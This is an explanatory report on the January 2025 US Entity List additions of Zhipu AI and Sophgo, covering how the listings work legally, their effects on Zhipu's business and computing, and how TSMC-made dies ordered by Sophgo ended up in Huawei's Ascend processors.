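# The US Entity List additions of Zhipu AI and Sophgo, January 2025

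## What the Entity List does and what was added to it in January 2025

On 15 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced that it was adding 27 companies to its Entity List. Nobody may send US-controlled goods, software or technology to the foreign parties on this list without a licence. BIS made the additions in two rules, which took effect the next day. One covered the AI developer Zhipu AI, its subsidiaries and a lithography company, and the other covered the chip designer Sophgo and companies linked to it.

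Zhipu AI and Sophgo are both based in Beijing. Zhipu develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Sophgo designs chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and AI processors, had been on the Entity List since 2019. A TSMC-made die (a single piece of silicon carrying a circuit) that matched a Sophgo order had turned up in one of Huawei's AI processors.

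### How a company gets onto the list

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign buyers who might pass goods on to programmes for weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The grounds for listing are now much broader. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, a company can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

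This standard is low, because reasonable cause falls well short of proof and a risk of future conduct is enough. The company need not have broken any export rule, and the activity need not have involved anything American. The facts must be specific, but BIS published only its conclusions in the two January notices.

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. Its members are the Departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any of these agencies can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all the members agree to wait. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can hold up a removal that the rest want. It may not be able to do so indefinitely, because an agency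 that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher committees, which don't need unanimity, and finally to the President.

A listed company can ask the committee to remove it by writing in English and including supporting documents. It stays restricted while the committee considers the request, and it cannot appeal the decision within BIS.

Entity List additions take effect without the public notice and comment that most US regulations go through, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them. In both January rules, BIS also invoked a second exemption, for military and foreign affairs. The rules gave extra time only to shipments already aboard a carrier on 16 January, which could go ahead on the old terms until 18 February 2025.

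Unless a listing changes the position, an exporter needs a licence only where the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require one. BIS's *General Prohibitions* sets out this default, and most ordinary goods going to most ordinary customers need no licence. An item can therefore be "subject to the EAR", meaning that the regulations cover it, without needing a licence. Nearly everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, as are US-origin goods wherever they are.

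Zhipu and Sophgo both received the widest kind of listing. Exporters now need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods such as office chairs, whenever one of the listed companies is the buyer, forwarding agent, recipient or final user. The exceptions that let exporters skip the application in other cases do not apply. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve.

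BIS says US companies may still do business with a listed party, including buying from it, though it treats any such dealing as a red flag. Banks may transfer a listed party's money if the payment has no link to an unlawful export. The restriction applies to the companies BIS names, and a separately incorporated affiliate that BIS has not named does not automatically fall under it.

### The two rules

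BIS published the Zhipu rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. Ten of its eleven new entries are for Zhipu. They cover the main company (Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology), five more in Beijing, and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS justified all ten in a single sentence, saying they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It named no product, contract or military customer.

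The eleventh entry is Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, better known as RSLaser. BIS listed it for co-developing lithography technology, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, for advanced chip plants in China. The notice does not connect it to Zhipu.

The same rule took three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organisations off the list. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, described the additions as consequences for those who support China's military modernisation and the removals as incentives for those who work with the United States, in BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025).

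The Sophgo rule, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), has sixteen entries, fourteen in China and two in Singapore (Sophgo Technologies Pte. Ltd. and PowerAir Pte. Ltd.). BIS gave fuller reasons in this rule, writing that the companies support or contribute directly to the development of advanced computing chips, and that these chips further China's work on advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. It added that the companies supply Chinese public security bodies and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei".

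That last phrase is the notice's only hint of the affair that had made Sophgo notorious. The notice does not mention TSMC or the die in Huawei's processor, and it cites a "risk" of diversion without alleging that Sophgo passed on any chips. It also contains a drafting error. BIS's explanation refers to Chengdu Suanfeng Technology, while the entry itself, which is the part with legal force, lists Chengdu Suanze Technology.

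### Footnote 4

The entries in both rules impose a license requirement for all items subject to the EAR and a presumption of denial for license applications. Every Sophgo entry, but no Zhipu entry, also cites footnote 4, which changes what counts as "subject to the EAR."

The EAR does not cover most goods made outside the United States. The main exceptions come from foreign direct product rules, which can subject a foreign-made item to the EAR because its maker used US technology, software or equipment. BIS first tied such a rule to individual entities on the Entity List in May 2020, in an interim rule under the *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) aimed at Huawei. It added footnote 1 to Huawei's entries.

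Footnote 4 works in much the same way. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it covers a foreign-made item only if the item meets one condition about how it was made and another about who the customer is.

- **Production.** The item is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software (the eligible categories are mostly electronics, computing and telecoms), or it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such US technology. Testing equipment counts.
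- **Customer.** The seller has "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal. It is also enough to know that the item will go into, or help to make, something that such a company produces, buys or orders.

If both conditions hold, the item is subject to the EAR and the usual Entity List restrictions apply, even if it contains no American parts. Since practically every modern chip plant, including TSMC's, uses some US equipment, the footnote in effect barred the world's foundries from making chips for Sophgo unless BIS granted a licence.

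The footnote also covers a broad range of products. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* lists the product as "any item", so a chip's performance is irrelevant. Sophgo's terms are in some ways harsher than those of footnote 1. Exporters can still use licence exceptions for the foreign-made goods that footnote 1 covers, and BIS reviews case by case the goods that can support only pre-5G telecoms equipment. Sophgo's entries include neither concession.

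### Which purchases the listings changed

The table shows how the two listings differ in their effect on a few example purchases. It assumes a commercial buyer in China and a Taiwanese foundry that uses US equipment.

| Purchase | Unlisted buyer in China | Zhipu | Sophgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server shipped from the US | Licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
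| Ordinary laptop shipped from the US | Usually no licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Modest chip made in Taiwan | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Advanced AI chip made in Taiwan | Licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Openly published software | No licence | No licence | No licence |

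The listings added least to the controls on AI servers. BIS's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers built around them, to anyone in China. The requirement was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's continuously updated text of the regulation. Even before its listing, Zhipu could not lawfully import such a server without a licence. The listing removed any licence exception that might have helped Zhipu and imposed a presumption of denial specific to the company, which would remain even if Washington relaxed the chip rules for Chinese buyers in general.

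The laptop is the clearest example of a new restriction. US exporters could usually send one to an ordinary firm in Beijing without a licence, but from 16 January they needed a licence to send one to Zhipu or Sophgo. Since 2020, however, the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) has required a licence, again with a presumption of denial, to send some fairly everyday electronics to "military end users" in China. An exporter who believed that Zhipu met that definition might therefore have needed a licence for a laptop even before the listing. After the listing, exporters needed one whether or not they believed this.

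The two listings have different effects on the modest Taiwanese chip (say, a controller for a washing machine). If the foundry sells it to Zhipu, the chip is neither in the United States nor of US origin. It could still be subject to the EAR if controlled US content made up more than 25% of its value, but that is unlikely for a chip, and BIS's method of calculation makes it less likely still. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the maker ignores Entity List restrictions when working out which US content is "controlled", and does not count technology used only to design or produce the chip. Zhipu's listing therefore cannot by itself push the chip over the 25% threshold.

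The other foreign direct product rules do not normally apply either. One of them covers goods for supercomputers in China, whoever the buyer is, so a seller who knew that the chip was going into such a supercomputer would need a licence. Otherwise Zhipu can buy the chip as freely as before. When the foundry sells the same chip to Sophgo, footnote 4 applies and the sale needs a licence.

By contrast, a separate foreign direct product rule already made an advanced AI chip from the same foundry subject to the EAR when it was bound for any buyer in China, as the November 2024 text of § 734.9 shows. Zhipu's listing therefore applies to that chip too. This is probably why the missing footnote matters so little to Zhipu, because the other rule already covered the foreign-made chips that a developer of language models most wants. Sophgo's business is having chips made, and the footnote took away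 its access to less advanced chips as well. It also made compliance simpler for foundries, which can now go by the customer's name instead of working out whether a Sophgo design falls just under the performance threshold for AI chips.

Neither listing covers openly published software. Software posted on a public website with no limits on further distribution is not subject to the EAR, and that exclusion overrides the foreign direct product rules, so footnote 4 doesn't make it subject to the EAR again. Published encryption code has to meet some extra conditions to qualify. Commercial software has no such exclusion. BIS requires a supplier to get an export licence before sending a subscription renewal key to a customer who was added to the Entity List after buying the program. Sophgo's engineers could therefore keep downloading open-source design tools, while a US vendor would have had to apply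 to BIS before renewing their access to a commercial one.

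## Zhipu AI: the accusation, the reply and the effects

Zhipu grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing and was five years old when BIS listed it. Its main product is a family of language models called GLM, which it began developing in 2020. In 2022 it released GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and let anyone download it. It released ChatGLM, a conversational model, in 2023 and GLM-4 in 2024. Zhipu gave this history in a statement on the day of the announcement, and Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* reproduces the statement in full.

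By the time of the listing, users had downloaded Zhipu's open models more than 30 million times, and a 3 billion yuan funding round had valued the company at over 20 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), according to *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist...* (Zhang, 2025). Alibaba and Tencent had invested, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. Chinese state funds were also keen on the company, and ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* connects their enthusiasm with its Tsinghua roots. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI developers made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

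### The accusation and the public evidence

BIS accused Zhipu, in one sentence, of advancing China's military modernisation and published no evidence for this. In the same Federal Register notice, it gave a fuller explanation for RSLaser, the lithography company, saying the technology would let China make its own advanced chips for military use. It did not explain how Zhipu's work would reach the armed forces. It also stated Zhipu's contribution as a fact, although a risk of future involvement would have been enough to list it.

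Zhipu's links to the Chinese state are much easier to document. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, from June 2025, cites more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment and "numerous government procurement contracts". OpenAI also reported that Zhipu helps set national AI standards, that its leaders often meet Communist Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang, and that it offers foreign governments ready-made AI servers built with Huawei.

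The prospectus for Zhipu's Hong Kong share listing supports the part about government customers. Zhipu earned about three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from on-premises work, which means installing models on a customer's own machines. ChinaTalk found that in the first nine months of the year, telecoms companies provided 13.6% of this on-premises revenue and other public-sector clients provided another 29.4%. State-owned firms dominate Chinese telecoms, and Zhipu's second-biggest customer was almost certainly a regional branch of China Telecom. Together, these two groups probably supplied around a third of Zhipu's total revenue.

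None of this is evidence of military use. Neither OpenAI nor ChinaTalk identifies a military or state-security customer, and OpenAI's one reference to military work repeats the BIS accusation. OpenAI competes with Zhipu for government business and would presumably have published stronger evidence if it had found any. BIS may hold evidence that it cannot release, but outsiders cannot assess it.

A weaker reading of the accusation is probably true. Any capable language model can help an army translate documents, sort intelligence or write software, and because Zhipu gives many of its models away, the Chinese military could use them without becoming a customer. But the same is true of the open models from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, so this reading doesn't explain why BIS chose Zhipu. Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government explains the choice better. MLex's *Addition of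 China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) treats the listing as a result of that closeness.

### The reply

Zhipu said in its statement that it strongly opposed the decision, "which lacks factual basis". BIS had made no specific charge for it to rebut. Zhipu also predicted that the listing would "not materially affect our business", saying it had its own end-to-end language-model technology.

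That is a reasonable answer to a worry about software and know-how. It doesn't deal with chips, which Zhipu does not make. The obvious defence on that point is that Zhipu had little left to lose, because earlier US bans on selling advanced AI chips to China already limited its access to the best hardware, as Bloomberg (2025) pointed out at the time. (Geopolitechs reported, wrongly, that footnote 4 applied to Zhipu as well.)

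The Chinese embassy in Washington had not responded by the time Reuters published its report on the listings. The foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian restated Beijing's usual position on such measures in June 2026, when he was asked about a separate Pentagon list. He said China had "consistently and firmly opposed" America's stretching of the concept of national security and its "unreasonable suppression of Chinese companies".

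### Revenue, investors and foreign customers

The headline figures fit Zhipu's prediction well. Its revenue rose 132%, from 312 million yuan in 2024 to 724 million in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. (This has been Zhipu's registered name since March 2025, though it is often called Z.ai abroad.) It also lost 4.7 billion yuan, up from 3.0 billion, mainly because it spent more than four times its revenue on research and development.

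Investors were willing to fund Zhipu despite its losses. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reported that the company priced its Hong Kong offering at HK$116.20 a share, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). Trading began on 8 January 2026, not quite a year after BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List. In June the company launched a plan to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing, in Shanghai, according to The Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas* (2026). In July it sought about $4 billion more in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026), at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share, roughly fourteen times the January price.

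American investors could not take part in the January offering, apparently because of a US rule on outbound investment rather than the Entity List. The rule, which took effect in January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese AI developers whether or not BIS has listed them. In a December 2025 notice, Knowledge Atlas Technology ruled out sales to "United States persons" as the rule defines them.

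The company's summary of risks in its annual results also suggests that it did not consider the listing one of its main problems. The summary includes dependence on outside suppliers of computing, tightening Chinese regulation and the chance that its models fall behind, but not the Entity List. It is expressly incomplete and refers investors to the prospectus for the rest, but the company would probably have included its main problems there.

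MLex had expected the listing to damage business confidence and international cooperation. The sales figures show little sign of this, partly because Zhipu had little foreign business to damage. In the first nine months of 2025 it earned almost 18 million yuan ($2.6 million) from on-premises work in Malaysia and Singapore and 860,000 yuan in the United States, and it had no other foreign on-premises customers. The listing did not stop American firms from buying from Zhipu. Zhipu's cloud services are easier to sell abroad, and the company says it has users in 218 countries and regions. It is harder to know whether the listing led some foreign governments to choose other suppliers.

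Zhipu might have grown faster without the listing, so growth on this scale does not prove that the listing was harmless. It is more useful to compare Zhipu's computing resources with those of Chinese developers that BIS did not list in January 2025.

### Chips and computing

Zhipu changed how it gets computing power around the time it was added to the Entity List. ChinaTalk found that some of its largest purchases in 2022 and 2023 were of hardware, but that by 2025 its five biggest suppliers were all cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84% in 2025, which the company attributed to buying computing as a service instead of leasing machines as it had before.

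A company that cannot lawfully receive an American server has an obvious motive to rent computing power. But MiniMax, a Chinese developer that was not among the January additions, also has no training clusters of its own, and it presents this to investors as a strategy. The two companies differ more in their suppliers. MiniMax uses some based in Singapore, while every cloud supplier that Zhipu disclosed is Chinese. My guess is that the listing may have narrowed Zhipu's choice, because a foreign cloud company would treat its name as a red flag. But a Beijing company with state customers might prefer Chinese suppliers anyway.

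Zhipu has also moved towards Chinese chips. For GLM-5, the flagship model it released in early 2026, its engineers rewrote the low-level code that moves data within and between processors. The company claims that GLM models now run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on leading foreign ones. This claim concerns inference, which means running a finished model. Training a new one is a harder test. According to OpenAI's report, some of Zhipu's projects abroad run on Huawei's Ascend processors. US restrictions on Nvidia's best chips gave Chinese developers in general a reason to switch, so the listing is only part of the reason for Zhipu's move.

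Zhipu still built competitive models. *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company was narrowing the gap with the leading American companies in cybersecurity models.

Zhipu has not had enough computing power to meet customer demand since February 2026. The company attributes the shortage to the popularity of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, which work through long tasks and process far more text than chatbots do. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% and what it charges developers for access to its models by 83%, but it still could not meet demand, which limits its growth.

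By November 2026 the limit was also affecting new models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Zhipu had been expected to release GLM-5.5 that month but may not do so until 2027, and attributes the delay to US limits on advanced computing outside China. Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) adds a second cause, protections against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Moonshot AI, a Beijing rival that BIS did not list in January 2025, faces the same problems and expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more. The delay to GLM-5.5 therefore seems to result from controls on Chinese developers generally. Zhipu was about right on the effect of the listing but underestimated the computing problem.

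Zhipu is also on a Taiwanese control list, according to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions and export-control lists. A Taiwanese chipmaker may therefore need its own government's permission to sell to Zhipu, even if US law doesn't restrict the sale. Taiwan may have been following the United States, but the database entry gives no reason for the listing.

### The H200 rule

Until January 2026, the listing added little to the general controls on advanced American AI chips. BIS then relaxed its presumption of denial for some of those chips, and the listing has mattered much more since.

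The new rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026), covers Nvidia's H200 AI processor and chips of similar or lower performance. Chips must have a "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of computing power) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS now judges applications to export these chips from the United States to China case by case, as long as the exporter certifies that the sale meets certain conditions.

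The new policy excludes Zhipu because the exporter must certify that no party to the transaction is subject to § 744.11, the Entity List section of the regulations. Nobody selling to Zhipu could truthfully certify this, and BIS reviews applications without the certification under the old presumption of denial. BIS added that the new policy applies where an application meets the criteria of more than one licensing policy, but this does not help Zhipu, because an application that names it as a party fails the new policy's criteria. A listed company therefore still faces a presumption of denial for the H200, while an unlisted competitor may not.

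The same condition covers remote access, and this part probably hurts Zhipu more because it gets its computing from Chinese cloud companies. If one of them buys H200s under the new policy, the exporter has to confirm that no Entity List company will be able to use the chips remotely. The exporter also has to give BIS the cloud company's procedures for screening customers and a list of the intended remote users in China. BIS also bars the cloud company from giving a listed party remote access to an algorithm that someone else trained on the chips.

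This effect comes from the listing itself, and its size depends on how many H200s reach Chinese cloud companies. BIS capped exports of each product, measured in computing power, at half of what American customers have received. It expected the change to add only about 100 licence applications a year, but one application can cover many chips, and Zhipu is short of computing power. Zhipu was still on the Entity List on 29 April 2026, according to the screening record *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*.

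### Whether Zhipu was the first

Only a fairly narrow definition makes Zhipu the first major Chinese AI lab on the Entity List, as people often describe it, or the first Chinese large-language-model company to be sanctioned, as Geopolitechs called it.

BIS added SenseTime and iFlytek, two of China's best-known AI companies, to the Entity List in October 2019, citing their part in the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Both now sell language models. According to Zhipu's prospectus, as reported by ChinaTalk, iFlytek had the largest share of the Chinese market for such models in 2024, at 9.4%. Zhipu was second with 6.6% and SenseTime fourth with 6.1%. By these figures, the market leader had already been on the Entity List for five years when BIS added Zhipu.

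In 2019, when SenseTime worked mainly on face recognition and iFlytek on speech recognition, BIS listed both companies for how the Chinese authorities used their products. Zhipu was founded to build general-purpose models, and BIS listed it for its AI research. Zhipu can fairly be described as the first company listed mainly for developing large language models, but it was not the first major Chinese AI company to be listed.

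### DeepSeek and the Pentagon's list

DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies could have joined Zhipu on the Entity List. An interagency committee approved adding them in 2025, but the Trump administration held back for fear of worsening relations with Beijing. Reuters first reported this in June 2026, when the administration had still not listed them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters report.

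American officials have said more in public against DeepSeek than BIS ever said against Zhipu. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Yet the Entity List condition applies to an exporter that wants to sell H200s to Zhipu, but not to one that wants to sell them to DeepSeek. The exporter to DeepSeek would still have to certify that the company was not a military end user, which might be difficult after that accusation. It is hard to find a difference in the published evidence that would justify this treatment, and timing explains it better. The Biden administration listed Zhipu in its last week, and by the time the question of listing DeepSeek arose, the Trump administration had other priorities with Beijing.

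The Entity List is separate from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though reports on these companies sometimes confuse the two. The Pentagon's list does not trigger the export licence requirements described above. The Pentagon added Tencent a week before BIS listed Zhipu. It added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, months after publishing an earlier version of the list and quickly withdrawing it without explanation. Alibaba called its inclusion "a mistake", and Baidu said there was "no credible justification" for its own.

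The Pentagon's list has few immediate legal consequences for many of the companies on it, according to The Straits Times' *China 'firmly opposed' to US blacklist of Chinese companies* (2026). The companies worry more about their reputations and tougher sanctions later, Liu reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026). The names of the two lists are therefore misleading about their force. The Pentagon calls Alibaba and Tencent military companies, but that label does not by itself disqualify them under the H200 rule. Zhipu, in which both have invested, is disqualified because it is on the Entity List.

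## Sophgo: how a TSMC-made die reached a Huawei processor

Huawei used to buy its AI chips from TSMC openly. TSMC made the original Ascend 910, an earlier version of the processor discussed here, until 2020, according to TechPowerUp's *Huawei Obtained Two Million Ascend 910B Dies from TSMC via Shell Companies* (2025). Huawei's 2019 listing did not at first restrict most foreign-made chips, but the foreign direct product rule of 2020 required TSMC to get a US licence to make chips for Huawei.

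The timing was bad for Huawei, which had planned to have TSMC make a 7-nanometre AI processor that year. (Generations of chip manufacturing technology are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.) Beijing was telling government agencies and many state firms to replace foreign technology within three years. Nvidia got the business instead of Huawei, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

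In October 2022 BIS added a second barrier, controls meant to stop every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips from using TSMC, whether or not BIS had listed the company. It tightened them a year later. Huawei's main alternative was SMIC, China's most advanced foundry. But a source told CSIS that each SMIC wafer, the silicon disc from which dies are cut, held about 80 Ascend dies, of which only about 16 worked fully.

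### From the orders to the listing

*US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (Freifeld, 2025) reports that Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which supplies bitcoin-mining equipment. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders with TSMC, so TSMC could lawfully make chips for it if they fell below the performance limits for China and were not meant for Huawei.

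The US House Select Committee on China (2026) dates the orders to 2023 and 2024. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to BIS that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as if they were its own products. He took the figure from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Moolenaar explained that this was possible because, before 2025, a Chinese customer could get restricted chips by lying to the foundry about the chips' specifications and final user.

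The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they work, found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei Ascend 910B. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. That month, TSMC told the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of customer chip "might have been diverted" to a restricted company or built into its product, according to its annual report for 2025, which does not name Sophgo or Huawei.

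In November the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips, with designs of 7 nanometres or smaller, to Chinese customers, including those that nobody had accused of helping Huawei. US officials evidently doubted that Sophgo was the only problem. TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the House Select Committee on China.

BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List two months later, on the same day it announced new checks for all foundries. TSMC had already stopped supplying Sophgo about three months before the listing, but the listing made it much harder for Sophgo to turn to another foundry.

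### Whether Sophgo was working for Huawei

A teardown is good evidence of where a chip came from. Engineers open the package, photograph the circuit and measure its layers, which vary by foundry and technology generation. They can also compare the layout with those of other chips to see whether the designs match. In 2025, TechInsights again used teardowns, this time on several samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next processor. It concluded that TSMC had made the dies and also found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

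A TSMC die in a Huawei product is, by itself, weak evidence of a crime, because it could be left over from the years when the trade was legal. Finding one in a processor bought in 2025 also doesn't prove that TSMC was still supplying Huawei, which could have been using a stockpile. The 910B case is serious because the die matched Sophgo's order, and establishing that match required the order itself as well as a microscopic examination of the die. The match doesn't show who arranged for the dies to reach Huawei, who was paid, or who at Sophgo or TSMC knew.

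Sophgo denies any involvement and wrote on its website that it had never had a "direct or indirect business relationship" with Huawei. Huawei did not immediately respond when Freifeld asked for comment on the listing.

American lawmakers of both parties disagree. Moolenaar, a Republican, calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to BIS that Huawei had used an "intermediary shell entity" to order potentially millions of chips from TSMC. Neither letter contains new evidence about Sophgo's intentions, as Moolenaar cites SemiAnalysis and Warren cites press reports. Alexandra Alper of Reuters writes, more cautiously, that Sophgo had chips made at TSMC that later turned up inside processors marketed by Huawei.

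The dies almost certainly reached Huawei. According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that they had "ended up in the hands of Huawei". Sophgo's denial is hard to reconcile with this, because the chip it had ordered as its own was the main computing die of Huawei's flagship processor. A dishonest distributor could have resold Huawei a chip that Sophgo had designed for its own customers, without Sophgo's knowledge, but that wouldn't explain why Huawei's flagship processor was built around it. The most likely explanation is that someone at Sophgo knew whose design it was, although no court or agency has published such a finding.

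Sophgo seems to have acted as a front in these orders, but calling it a "front company" may be misleading because it had a real business. It designed chips and, according to BIS, supplied Chinese public security bodies. Having a real business would also have made it a more convincing customer.

### How many dies Huawei received

Unnamed government officials told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei had all of them. CSIS added the caveat "if true". A month later, analysts cited by Reuters put the number of chips matching the design at nearly 3 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives more than 2.9 million. The two higher figures are close enough that they may not be independent.

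The number of processors Huawei could build depends on the model, because a 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. Joining two dies and their memory into a 910C also ruins some units, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% survived. The table shows how many processors each estimate implies if Huawei used every die in one model or the other.

| Estimate | Dies | 910Bs, at most | 910Cs before losses | 910Cs at 75% survival |
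|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | About 1.1 million |

The US Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in China in 2025, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), the same House committee under another name. On these figures, the dies from TSMC were enough for roughly four to five and a half times that many 910Cs. The committee didn't specify which Ascend model the projection counts. If it counts 910Bs, which need only one die each, the stockpile was enough for ten years or more of production at that rate.

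Huawei's actual shipments were far above 200,000, and the stockpile probably explains the difference. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Huawei needed about 2.4 million dies for the two years, counting one die for every unit that was not a 910C and allowing for failed 910Cs. SMIC supplied some of them, but the TSMC dies alone could have covered all of them on SemiAnalysis's estimate and more than four-fifths on CSIS's.

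Huawei's processor output also depended on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the die and feeds it data. CSIS thinks Huawei probably had enough, because news of a planned American ban on selling this memory to China leaked in August 2024 and the ban took effect only in December. Industry sources said Huawei used those months to stockpile at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung.

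The finished processors are useful but less capable than Nvidia's. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running a finished model, and that Ascend chips are unattractive for training. By that measure, 750,000 910Cs would match about 450,000 H100s in serving users, which makes this a very large breach. xAI's Colossus, which CSIS described in early 2025 as the world's largest AI computing cluster, had 200,000 H100s. Some of the dies may be in the Ascend processors that Zhipu uses abroad.

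*Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*, by the German research institute MERICS, is more encouraging for Washington. It accepts that the affair raises doubts about the controls, but argues that Huawei's need for TSMC's dies shows how hard China finds it to make such chips itself. SMIC's poor yields support this, as does Huawei's design for 2026, the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres where the 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI, an American research group, thinks Huawei probably shrank them because smaller dies are easier to make without defects, and it expects the 950 to depend much more on Chinese manufacturing. But both points are about making chips in China, and Huawei got through 2024 and 2025 largely because the controls on buying them abroad had failed.

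### Sophgo and TSMC since the listing

The effect on Sophgo's business is harder to trace than the effect on Zhipu's. Sophgo lost access to TSMC in October 2024, and footnote 4 then cut it off from the other foundries, including Samsung, which would otherwise have been an obvious alternative.

On paper it also includes SMIC, which relies on American tools. But SMIC makes Huawei's chips despite similar restrictions, so it might well make Sophgo's. Sophgo would still have to compete for scarce capacity, and industry sources told CSIS that Huawei has more leverage over SMIC than any other customer and can limit how much of its output goes to rival chip designers. Huawei, the company Sophgo is accused of helping, may therefore be able to restrict production of any advanced AI chips Sophgo still wants to sell.

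TSMC also faces an unresolved Commerce Department investigation into its work for Sophgo. In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it, according to The Japan Times (2025). US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales. If SemiAnalysis is right that the wafers were worth about $500 million, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion, so the reported settlement would be close to the maximum.

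BIS has not always gone that far. In 2023 the American hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, a little over a quarter of the value of the drives it had shipped to Huawei (more than $1.1 billion). A penalty in the same proportion to $500 million would cost TSMC less than $140 million. But in early 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials settled a case involving SMIC for $252.5 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). That was the most the rules allow, about twice the value of the shipments, which was roughly $126 million.

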